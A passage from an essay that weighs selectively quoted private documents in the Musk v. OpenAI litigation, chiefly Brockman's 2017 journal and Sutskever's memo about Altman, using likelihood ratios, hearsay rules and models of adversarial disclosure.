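OpenAI claimed more in its commentary than its extract shows. It wrote that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today," in which a non-profit controls a public benefit corporation and owns part of it, but nobody in the printed notes discusses which entity would control the other. OpenAI also credited Sutskever, not Musk, with suggesting that the for-profit should be connected to the mission, although Musk had asked for something essentially philanthropic before Sutskever first spoke.

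### "We truly want the b-corp"

OpenAI says the talks about a for-profit fell through that month because Musk's co-founders would not give him absolute control, and that he then began urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. On 6 November 2017, Brockman was writing about what to do next. Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans" and quoted Brockman's line that the "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp."

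The longer extract begins with notes of a conversation that included Altman. Sutskever has "some pref for b-corp" but "can be made happy in the non-profit world." Altman would like Musk to stay on board, but tells the other two that if they won't be happy with the non-profit, they should all work out the b-corp. A line about a breakfast between Brockman and Sutskever comes next, followed by the conclusion that the lawyers quoted. The lawyers left out the next two sentences, in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever also wanted to get back to work and that "it's not super clear how we get there."

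Sutskever expressed flexibility before the breakfast at which the two men reached their conclusion, so his remark can't soften that conclusion much, though it looks like OpenAI's best point. The sentence about not knowing how to get there matters more, because it suggests a strong preference without a worked-out plan. That is less than the lawyers' phrase "secretly had other plans" implies.

On the separate question of whether the preference was secret, OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever had shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff, but the extract neither confirms nor contradicts that. It is also unclear which b-corp Brockman had in mind. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who acted as a go-between for Musk, said there had been more than 20 variations on the for-profit plan.

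Tom's Hardware dropped the "not" from the omitted sentence, quoting it as "it's super clear how we get there," which turns an admission of uncertainty into a boast. It also placed the line after a meeting at which the founders had reaffirmed the non-profit to Musk, whereas in OpenAI's extract the line follows breakfast with Sutskever. Both could be true if the breakfast came after the meeting, but the line looks much more two-faced in the Tom's Hardware version.

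### The "lie" and the stolen non-profit

The third passage sounds the worst. The lawyers wrote that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans from Musk" and supported this with three quotations from one exhibit.

In the first passage, Brockman writes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." The next line of the notes, which the lawyers omitted, begins "statement must be." Brockman then drafts a different statement for Musk, saying that they have concerns right now and want to see how fundraising goes. He is rejecting the first wording because it might turn out to be false.

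"Committed" may also have had a narrower meaning than it seems to. OpenAI says Musk was asking Brockman, Altman and Sutskever to commit by accepting a set of terms. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of Brockman's trial testimony, they would have to stay for two years, promise not to recruit OpenAI's employees after leaving, and give Musk two more board seats. They did not agree. On this reading, Brockman was worried about accepting Musk's terms in bad faith.

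A few lines later, though, the longer extract contains something worse for Brockman than anything in the first quotation. He writes that he is not feeling great about all this and that "the true answer is that we want him out," which was not in the statement he had just drafted. The omitted text therefore makes it less likely that he planned to lie to Musk and more likely that he planned to tell him only part of the truth. A reader who multiplies a likelihood ratio below one for the draft statement by a ratio above one for the "true answer" may end up with about the same odds as after reading only the lawyers' quotation.

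In the second quotation, Brockman predicts that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit. Just before this in the longer notes, he writes that converting OpenAI would mean "a very nasty fight." The lawyers ended their quotation with a full stop after "for profit," but Brockman's sentence continued "just without him."

Without those three words, Brockman admits hiding that he still wanted a for-profit, which fits the accusation that the founders abandoned a charitable mission behind Musk's back. With them, he may be admitting only that he hid a wish to leave Musk out, which is a grievance between business partners. The full sentence is still bad for OpenAI, because it contains "correctly" and "weren't honest" and adds a motive for pushing Musk out. Musk's lawyers may just have wanted a shorter quotation. Their next one includes the idea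 of converting "without him," so they weren't hiding it from the judge.

In the third quotation, Brockman writes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt." In the longer notes, he has just left a meeting with Musk that he thinks went as well as it could have. Musk had told him that nobody would give them the sums they needed, but had encouraged them to try. Cohen reported that Brockman wrote the entry partly before the meeting and partly after it. The filing's paragraph seems to combine two quotations from before the meeting, which had improved his mood, with a third from after it.

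The third quotation is a moral judgment against doing something, whether it is read alone or in full. The dispute is about whether OpenAI later did it anyway. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm inside the non-profit in March 2019. His resignation is a good answer to the claim against OpenAI if "without him" meant after forcing him out, but not if it meant without his consent, and the notes fit both meanings.

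Retellings soon dropped the qualification. *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court* summarised Musk's lawyers as alleging that Brockman had explicitly discussed "stealing a charity," which was close to Musk's favourite phrase on the witness stand. In the entry the lawyers quoted, Brockman wrote "steal the non-profit" and called it wrong.

### Testing the rebuttal

OpenAI's post deserves the same scrutiny as Musk's filing. Its journal extracts have a gap, marked with dots in square brackets, between Brockman's worry about dishonesty and his account of the meeting with Musk. Readers cannot tell whether the missing text concerns a software bug or a third party's private life, or contains another sentence like "we want him out." But Musk's lawyers had the journal and every reason to publish anything damning in the missing text. As the months passed without such a disclosure,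 an innocent explanation for the gap became more likely.

OpenAI also took quotations out of context in its own commentary. It quoted Brockman's note that Sutskever felt "we morally should not be kicking elon out," and a list of options that put the b-corp first and a well-funded non-profit second. Neither appears in the extracts printed above the commentary, so readers can't see what surrounds them. Other claims in the commentary, such as that Musk talked about his children controlling advanced AI, have no document attached. Altman later repeated this claim under oath, and Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quoted him as recalling that Musk had said of his control, "maybe I should pass it to my children." Altman's testimony is better evidence than the post because he risked a perjury charge if he invented the remark, although he had as much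 to gain from it as OpenAI did.

Finally, OpenAI chose which quotations to answer, calling its three passages "just a few examples." Tom's Hardware listed entries that the post did not address, including one in which Brockman called this their only chance to get away from Musk and asked what would take him to $1 billion "financially." He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics." Tom's Hardware was wrong to list the lines about a nasty fight, which OpenAI had printed, but the $1 billion question is missing from the post.

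OpenAI did not supply context for Brockman's question, which suggests that it had no surrounding text that made the question sound better. But a founder negotiating over shares in a new company will think about money whether or not he means to deceive anyone, so the question's likelihood ratio for deception is probably not far above one. The entry is stronger evidence against the idea that Brockman cared only about the mission.

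The date of Brockman's question affects how bad it looks. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) dates it to only days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Cohen mentions an August 2017 entry in which Brockman weighed money against the mission. If that is the same entry, Brockman wrote it while everyone, including Musk, was still negotiating over a for-profit, and it does not contradict anything Musk had been told. The phrase about accepting Musk's terms would fit either date.

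### Disclosure against interest

Some of the material OpenAI published hurt the company, including the lines "we want him out" and "just without him." Such disclosures against interest generally deserve more weight than the same material from an opponent, who may have searched the archive for the worst line.

In the earlier example, a damaging message had a likelihood ratio of 5 if nobody had searched for it, and about 1.15 if an accuser had searched 100 messages to find one. Suppose the company publishes one of its messages to prove something unrelated, such as a date, and it turns out to be damaging. The company was not searching for damaging messages, so the ratio is 5 again.

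That reasoning assumes that the company could have withheld the material and avoided some harm by doing so. Withholding the line "we want [Musk] out" would have done little for OpenAI because it was already public. Tom's Hardware found it in the court document circulating on X. If OpenAI had cut the line from the extract, Musk's lawyers could have pointed to the omission within hours. OpenAI therefore deserves only a little credit for candour.

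If OpenAI had kept only what helped it, it would have replaced the "true answer" sentence with an ellipsis. Leaving the sentence in makes it more likely that OpenAI reproduced that part of the notes unchanged. The ellipsis a few paragraphs later is a reason not to assume the same of the whole entry.

The most valuable disclosure is in the commentary, where OpenAI acknowledged that in early November its leaders had "privately considered removing Elon from our board." Brockman's journal had already made this hard to deny, and now no one can reasonably argue that he was only venting. OpenAI said its leaders did not remove Musk because they thought it would be wrong. That explanation serves OpenAI's interests, so readers should treat it like any other defence.

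The words "just without him" are harder to classify because they hurt OpenAI on the question of whether its leaders treated Musk fairly, but help it on the question of whether they hid their wish for a for-profit. A disclosure can go against a party's interest on one claim and serve it on another, so it deserves extra weight only on the first claim.

### The witnesses

The notes helped Musk get a trial. OpenAI had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which ends a case early when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), she quoted the notes when she refused, reasoning that one of several possible interpretations would support Musk's claim of fraud. At that stage, judges have to read ambiguous evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, so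 her ruling shows that Musk's reading was possible, but not whether she thought it likely.

Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him before OpenAI's own lawyers did, so the jurors heard the harshest presentation of the journal first. Lopatto, in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*, described his answers as evasive and pedantic, and noted that he often asked to see documents in context. That request was fair for the September call and the b-corp entry, where the surrounding text does change the meaning, but context would have helped him less with "we want him out."

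Musk's lawyer, Molo, pressed Brockman on the $1 billion question. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Brockman disclosed a stake worth almost $30 billion, and that Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the non-profit. The size of the stake was dramatic, but it is weak evidence of how Brockman acted in 2017, because he would be just as rich today whether or not he had dealt honestly with Musk.

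Brockman said the "morally bankrupt" line was about voting Musk off the board. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* quoted him as thinking that removing Musk would have served the mission, "but it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror." This explanation fits the surrounding notes, where he had written that they wanted Musk out. It is also what he would be expected to say with his fortune and position at stake, and he had months to prepare it.

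Brockman also explained more broadly that the journal was a stream of consciousness in which he tried out different viewpoints and sometimes wrote down other people's thoughts or copied in their messages. Some of the notes support this. One paragraph complains about famous donors who never visited the office and about having had to provide 70% of the cash. Quoting it without its opening words, "he was like," would attribute Musk's complaints to Brockman. But a witness can explain away almost any line in a diary this way, so the explanation needs some support in the text each time. The sentence about the "true answer" is not attributed to anyone else, and Brockman wrote it as "we."

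Brockman also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit, according to *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026). In Piedmont Exedra's account of his testimony, the three founders did tell Musk that they would accept the existing non-profit arrangements, then refused the conditions he attached to new donations. Both statements can be true if the founders accepted the arrangements for the time being without promising to keep them. Musk's side would call that the concealment described in the notes.

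Atkins (2026) reported in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Atty Of Tricking Jury In Fiery Cross* that Musk, under cross-examination, repeatedly accused OpenAI's lawyer of asking false and misleading questions designed to trick the jury. Musk told jurors that his majority stake in the proposed for-profit would have been diluted quickly. Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract to that effect. If Altman's account is true, Musk's refusal to sign is better evidence of what he wanted than his later description of it.

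The livestream of Brockman's testimony peaked at about 1,200 viewers, so most of the public saw only what reporters chose to quote. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) concluded after two weeks that neither side had produced decisive evidence. It quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial depended on whom the jurors believed.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. The jurors therefore did not have to say whom they believed about 2017. OpenAI had argued that any harm Musk complained of took place before 2021, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Musk had testified that he did not become concerned until late 2022 that Altman was trying to "steal the charity," according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side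 of OpenAI's beginnings*.

A short summary can misstate a verdict as easily as it can misstate a diary. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) first described a verdict that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach" Musk's charitable trust. Its next sentence explained that the jurors had needed to answer only two of the form's eight questions because the claims came too late. The jurors therefore did not decide whether there had been a breach.

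The verdict is therefore almost no evidence about which interpretation of the notes is right. If Musk's co-founders had deceived him thoroughly, he would probably have discovered his claim later, so an early filing deadline is slightly more likely if they hadn't. But Musk could have been deceived in 2017 and had every reason to know it by 2020. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Brockman had misled Musk in November 2017 should have changed that estimate by only a few percentage points after the verdict.

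Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling was publicly known by early December 2026, and a notice of appeal from July belongs to a separate trade-secret case involving his company xAI. The appeal may also do little to help readers interpret the notes. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicted that the court would keep to a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

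### Context that the public cannot read

OpenAI raised a similar objection to selective quotation in *Raine v. OpenAI*, but there it could not show the public the surrounding text. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, and their complaint quoted from his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that November that the complaint used selective portions of the chats, which needed more context, and gave the court the fuller transcripts under seal. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

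The seal does not count against anyone, since any decent company would hesitate to publish a dead teenager's private messages. But a reader can give the claim about context only modest weight. A company whose transcripts helped it would almost always say so, and perhaps seven in ten companies whose transcripts did not help would say the same, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. By contrast, Musk's critics could point to the word "transition" in the notes of the September call, which anyone could look up.

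The figure of 100 is more useful than the general claim because the family's lawyers and the judge could compare it with the transcripts, and OpenAI would face consequences if it were wrong. But a reader would also need to know how many messages Adam Raine and ChatGPT exchanged over months of conversation, and what ChatGPT wrote in the conversations his parents quoted.

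## What private documents show about intentions

A reader who has the full text of a private note still has to decide what it is evidence of. People who accuse a company of intending something all along may mean that a founder once wished for it, that the founders preferred it, that they planned it, that they broke a promise, or that the organisation had decided on it. A document can be strong evidence for one of these accusations and nearly useless as evidence for another.

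### From a wish to a decision

A single diary line can establish a passing wish, which may be gone the next day, but it gives very little evidence of what the person will do. A preference lasts longer. Someone who prefers a for-profit company to a non-profit will choose it each time the question comes up, so a reader needs notes from several dates to establish a preference, or evidence that the person gave something up to get it.

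People with a plan have decided roughly what to do first, who will do it and when, and they usually leave task lists, draft contracts or instructions to lawyers. Sutskever distinguished planning from considering on 1 October 2025, when lawyers in the Musk case questioned him under oath about Altman's firing. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy of the public pages, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked how long he had been planning to propose it. He replied that "planning" was the wrong word, because removing Altman had not been feasible until several directors left the board, but that he had considered it for at least a year. Press accounts of his trial testimony differ on what he did during that time. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, which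 suggests a plan. Bloomberg Law reported that he spent about a year thinking about his concerns, which may show only a preference.

The best evidence of a promise is what the other person heard or received. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports that, at a January 2026 hearing, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said a jury must decide whether Altman promised Musk at OpenAI's founding that it would not convert to a for-profit. Brockman's private notes from 2017 can't show what Altman told Musk in 2015, but they bear on whether the founders meant what they later told him. American law treats a promise the speaker never intended to keep as a kind of fraud, so the date of a private note matters. A note from the week of the promise can show that it was insincere, but one from two years later may show only that somebody changed their mind.

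A group has a settled intention when the people with authority to decide have done so by the procedure that binds the group. Minutes, votes and signed resolutions are the natural evidence of this. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that four OpenAI directors signed a document on 16 November 2023 that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. That document is better evidence of what the board intended than the directors' private messages, although it doesn't settle why they did it.

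One director's memory of what the others wanted is much weaker evidence. Just after the firing, the directors talked to the rival AI developer Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that he recalled Helen Toner as the most supportive. Toner publicly disputed his recollection in a reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, and said she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen. Sutskever described the talks as extremely brief, so the board may never have formed a joint view.

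### "They wrote it privately, so they meant it"

Readers often go straight from a private document to a company's intentions. The argument has four premises:

1. People are candid in private writing.
2. The writer was stating a view, and was not just trying one out.
3. The writer still held the view when the company acted.
4. The writer spoke for the company.

If a reader thinks each premise is 80% likely, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but this argument would not establish it.

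People are not always candid in private, because they are usually writing to someone they want to influence. Over 14 hours during the weekend after Altman's firing, he and Murati exchanged 78 text messages. She told him that things looked "very bad" and that she hoped Microsoft's Nadella could help undo the decision. The texts are authentic, and someone who had only them would think her a loyal ally. But she had also given Sutskever much of the material he used against Altman, which was equally private and authentic, and Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team about her part in the decision.

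The best reply is that each set may be candid about something different. Murati could have wanted Altman to manage better without wanting him fired, and she testified that her complaints were "completely management related". People who expect no outside reader also lose some reasons to pretend, and can admit motives they would leave out of a press release. A diarist, for example, has no investor to reassure. So the premise is fairly safe for a diary, but less safe for a message to someone whose help the writer needs.

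The second premise fails when people use writing to argue with themselves. An employee may draft a resignation letter to find out how it feels, then delete it. Brockman gave this sort of explanation for his journal. Sometimes the wording gives reason to doubt such an explanation, since a writer who puts "conclusion is" before a sentence is probably not just experimenting. The rest of the archive can also give reason to doubt it. Someone who was trying out opposite views should have written some entries on the other side, so the explanation looks weak if the journal has ten entries for a plan and none against it.

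Views also change. Suppose a founder's opinion about a company's structure has a 10% chance of changing in any month. It then has a 19% chance (0.9 to the power of 16) of lasting the 16 months between Brockman's notes of November 2017 and OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm. If the monthly chance of changing is 2%, the chance of lasting is 72%. Sutskever changed his mind about what to do within days. He voted to fire Altman, then signed a letter supporting his return.

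But the reversal does not prove that Sutskever had stopped distrusting Altman. In the deposition he recalled a meeting where executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever said that for him, at that point, it definitely was not. Someone who wanted the company to survive could want Altman back without trusting him any more than before. A document often shows what its author believes about a person more reliably than it predicts what the author will do next.

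The last premise matters most when the accusation is against a company. Sutskever kept his case against Altman from most of his colleagues, and more than 750 employees later signed the letter threatening to quit over the firing, with Murati's name first. His private writing was a poor guide to what OpenAI as a whole wanted. But some people can commit an organisation and others can't. Sutskever had a vote on the board, and three other directors voted with him, so his view was the board's decision for a few days. An engineer with the same opinion could not have done that. Readers should look for the step at which a private view became an official one, such as a vote or a signed order.

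### Why courts let such writings in

American courts admit private writings for reasons that only partly overlap with the candour argument. Rule 801(d)(2), an exemption from the hearsay rule, let Musk's lawyers use Brockman's own words against him. Course notes from Indiana University divide these opposing-party statements into five types. When the party is a company, the most useful type is a statement an employee made, while employed there, about a matter within the scope of the job. An engineer's message about a fault in the product can count as the company's own statement, but gossip from the same engineer about the finance department probably can't.

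The committee that drafted the federal rules allowed a party's own statements to be used against it because the adversary system lets the party answer them in court, rather than because it thought them reliable. The committee did not require a guarantee of trustworthiness or first-hand knowledge from the speaker. A company's memo can therefore be used against it even if the writer was repeating what colleagues said, provided the colleagues were also employees talking about their work.

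Rule 803(3) is closer to the candour argument. It allows as evidence a statement of the speaker's state of mind at the time, such as a motive, intent or plan, whichever side offers it. A textbook chapter, *Present Mental Condition*, explains that speakers don't have to rely on memory, because they are describing what they think at that moment, and are unlikely to misperceive their own thoughts. It adds that these statements are often more reliable than later testimony and may be a court's only evidence of what someone was thinking. Some judges also ask whether the person had time to reflect and make something up, although the rule doesn't mention this.

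Apart from certain questions about wills, the exception does not cover a statement of "memory or belief" offered to prove the fact remembered or believed. Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2021) gives this limit in wording identical to the federal rule. If a founder writes "I intend to convert the company", the exception covers the note as evidence of that intention. If the founder writes "Musk agreed last week that we could convert", the exception does not cover the note as evidence that Musk agreed. Similarly, Sutskever's written view that Altman lied could show that Sutskever distrusted Altman, which helps to explain the firing, but the exception does not allow its use as proof that Altman lied.

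Once a judge admits a document, jurors may consider it, but admission doesn't establish that the writer was sincere, well informed, consistent or speaking for colleagues. Gonzalez Rogers was stricter about journalism. In her March 2026 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she excluded as hearsay a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's firing, including the passages that lawyers had read to the former director Tasha McCauley in her deposition. None of the article's authors was going to testify. The judge let lawyers ask Toner about an article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist, because a witness can be questioned about her own words. Readers outside court rely heavily on reports like the excluded one, and they have to work out for themselves who knew what.

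### What Sutskever had checked

By the autumn of 2023 Sutskever had told the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, about his concerns. They asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo by a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining executives and setting them against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

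In the deposition, Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked Sutskever whether he had been careful about what he included. Sutskever said that he had been pretty careful, and that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. Eddy then asked him about individual claims.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he had checked |
|---|---|---|
| The startup investor Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, describing a talk with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | Did not ask Lightcap |
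| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman misreported a colleague's opinion about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati and her screenshots | Did not ask the colleague, Jason Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati's screenshots | Did not ask Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between them |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Knew it first-hand |

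Sutskever said he had not spoken to the people he named because it hadn't occurred to him and he had fully believed Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He had thought he knew Altman's position on that review, but said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had since learned no facts that changed his view of it, but he now regarded second-hand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two other colleagues, but did not know whether they had.

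The table overstates how badly Sutskever sourced the memo as a whole, because Eddy represented OpenAI and had reason to ask about the weakest items. The public pages are also a selection, 27 from a transcript of more than 350. But Sutskever's answer about "most or all" of the screenshots covers all 52 pages of the memo, and he gave it to Musk's lawyer, who had no wish to weaken the memo.

Sutskever told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had nothing to gain by confirming accusations against its chief executive, so his confirmation that he had believed them deserves extra weight. His admissions that he had not checked things deserve a little less weight because they help OpenAI, although they also embarrass him.

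Sutskever's reliance on Murati was riskier for some claims than for others. If she gave him a screenshot of a text Altman had written, the words are Altman's, and the only danger is that she picked the worst ones. The Y Combinator story passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever, and any of them could have misunderstood or embellished it.

Murati stood by her criticisms in her own deposition. She testified that she had checked with Kwon about the safety review and confirmed that he and Altman were not saying the same thing, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). That claim had therefore been checked, but by the person making it. WilmerHale could have checked the rest, and Sutskever confirmed that its lawyers had interviewed him, but OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review did not report on individual claims.

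### Counting one informant once

When two documents come from separate observers, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. When the second repeats the first, multiplying counts the same evidence twice. The correct rule is

ratio for both documents = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

and the last term is

P(second document, if the claim is true and the first exists) ÷ P(second document, if the claim is false and the first exists)

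Suppose an executive tells a colleague that the chief executive lied. She would say this in 80% of cases where it was true and 20% where it was false, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The colleague believes her and records the claim in a memo nine times in ten, whether or not it is true. Given her report, the memo therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A reader who started at 50% should be at 80% after reading both documents. Treating the memo as independent evidence and multiplying 4 by 4 would give 94%.

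If the colleague had asked a witness first, he might have included the claim in 95% of the cases where it was true and 30% of those where it was false. The memo would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 3.2, bringing the reader to 93%. Most of a second document's value as evidence comes from the checking its writer did.

An accusation is somewhat stronger evidence when the same person repeats it under oath. Suppose 95% of truthful accusers would repeat their accusation at the risk of prosecution for perjury, compared with 70% of those who had invented or exaggerated theirs. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so a reader who was 80% confident in the accusation would become about 84% confident.

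In Altman's case, the memo, the directors' decision and much of the later reporting overlap. In video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner said that the decision had "no one single cause", but that a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her. She also testified that what Murati and Sutskever brought had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Murati's testimony, the memo and the directors' conclusion are therefore not three independent sources, because each relies at least partly on Murati.

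Some of the evidence does not depend on Murati, including the conflicting assurances to Sutskever and Pachocki and Toner's account. Toner said in 2024 that after years of explanations from Altman, all four directors had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024). She also said that after she published a paper that favoured Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed her leaving with Altman, thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to go. Together with Altman's apology in 2024, this means that people with different interests agree there was a dispute, and Sutskever's account fits Toner's claim that Altman wanted her out. The claim that Altman lied about it still comes mainly from Toner and the directors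 he spoke to.

If a reader gives Murati's material a ratio of 4, and the Pachocki episode and the directors' own experience 2 each, the combined ratio is 16. Treating five documents about the firing as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 4, would give 1,024. The individual ratios are guesses, but the gap between the two results comes almost entirely from how the evidence is counted.

### Searching after the outcome

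People usually look for documents about an intention after they know what happened, so they search for entries that foreshadow that outcome and don't look for entries that pointed to a different one.

Suppose a founder writes 40 notes in a year about the company's future. If undecided, the founder writes ten in favour of each of four options: converting to a for-profit, staying a non-profit, merging or closing down. If already settled on converting, the founder writes 30 in favour of it. The company converts, and someone publishes three notes drawn at random. All three are about 34 times as likely to favour converting if the founder was settled as if the founder was undecided. But lawyers searching for three such notes would find them in either journal, so the ratio would be 1. Had the company merged instead, lawyers could have found three notes in the undecided founder's journal that seemed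 to predict the merger. This can happen even with a small archive if the writer considered several futures.

In a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before Altman was fired, Murati wrote that constant panic over projects and goals was creating "chaos and churn". Field reported that she apparently shared her list of complaints with Altman directly, and she proposed that he get informed and come to her with his concerns. The document would look like ordinary feedback from a frustrated manager if he had stayed in post without interruption, but readers who know what happened in November 2023 may see the start of a campaign to remove him.

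People can also search for evidence with a conclusion in mind before there is any outcome. Sutskever had already told the independent directors what he thought of Altman when they asked him for supporting screenshots. Nobody seems to have asked him for screenshots of Altman being straightforward with people, so Sutskever's memo could not show how typical the bad episodes were.

Lawyers' requests have the same effect because they cover documents about the events in dispute. At Sutskever's deposition, his lawyer said that Musk's team had never requested Sutskever's memo about Brockman. Molo disagreed, and the court later ordered Sutskever to produce it.

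Readers can partly correct for hindsight by asking how many documents would look just as prophetic if events had gone the other way. For Brockman, they can check what he wrote in the months when he and his co-founders were considering other arrangements. They can also give more weight to evidence found in a search for something else. In March 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that Magistrate Judge Wang had granted a request for Brockman's journal by plaintiffs in the separate copyright litigation against OpenAI. Those plaintiffs have little reason to care whether Brockman meant to keep OpenAI a non-profit in 2017. If they quote a passage about training data that also mentions the non-profit, that mention will be closer to a random draw from the journal than anything Musk's lawyers chose.

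## Opposing parties who each select

Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each published what suited them. Whether two biased selections add up to a fair one depends on how much each side can show, what each side holds, and whether anyone listens to both. Trials rest on the assumption that they do. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that somebody will then have a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court will see all of it. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers.

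### Two reporters and ten flips

Suppose the coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time is flipped ten times and gives seven heads and three tails. Two reporters see every flip and never lie. One wants the listener to believe that the coin favours heads, and the other that it favours tails. If between them they report all seven heads and all three tails, the listener has the complete record, and the odds of a heads bias are 16:1, a probability of about 94%.

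A single reporter who named every head would have told the listener just as much, provided the listener knew that rule and the total of ten flips. The second reporter helps a listener who knows neither. A trusting listener who hears only about the seven heads reaches 128:1. When the other reporter names three tails, that listener divides by eight and reaches 16:1 without considering either reporter's motives.

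If each reporter can disclose only three flips, picked at random from those that suit them, the listener hears of three heads and three tails whenever the ten flips include between three and seven heads. This is equally likely with either coin, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The listener knows six of the ten results but has learned nothing about the bias.

The listener does learn something if one reporter can't find enough flips to report. A tails reporter who can name only two tails reveals that the other eight flips were heads, which gives odds of 64:1. How often this happens depends on how many flips the reporters can choose from.

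| Flips each side may name | Chance that the listener learns the exact count, if the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 5 | 100% |

Letting each side show half the flips is always enough, because heads and tails cannot both make up more than half. Litigants can show far less. If a team wrote 200,000 messages and each side attaches forty to its brief, both will find forty that help them whatever happened, and the reader is in the same position as the listener who heard of three heads and three tails. The reader learns more from an exhibit list when the party stopped adding to it with space left over.

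### When opposed interests are enough

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision-maker who understands strategy, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want may not need competition, because they can draw the right conclusion when a party stays silent. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who lacks those advantages, but it can make up for the lack if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

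Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that the unsophisticated decision-maker in this work learns a fact only when somebody presents it. Suppose such a judge is setting damages and the full evidence supports $60 million. If the documents shown so far have the judge leaning towards $80 million, the defendant has a reason to produce the rest, which would lower the award to $60 million. If the judge is leaning towards $40 million, the plaintiff has a reason to produce the rest and raise it. One side therefore wants to add evidence until the judge reaches $60 million, so the judge gets the right answer without asking why a party showed one document and not another.

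The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, on one of the two economists, lists the conditions. The parties must be equally informed, both must have verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that a naive decision-maker would reach with full information. If only the plaintiff holds the documents, a judge leaning towards $80 million will stay at that figure because the defendant cannot correct it. Discovery brings a lawsuit closer to these conditions by giving both sides many of the same records. Readers of a leak lack this protection in the first week, when the company knows its whole archive and the leaker may know only one folder.

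### What favourable evidence costs

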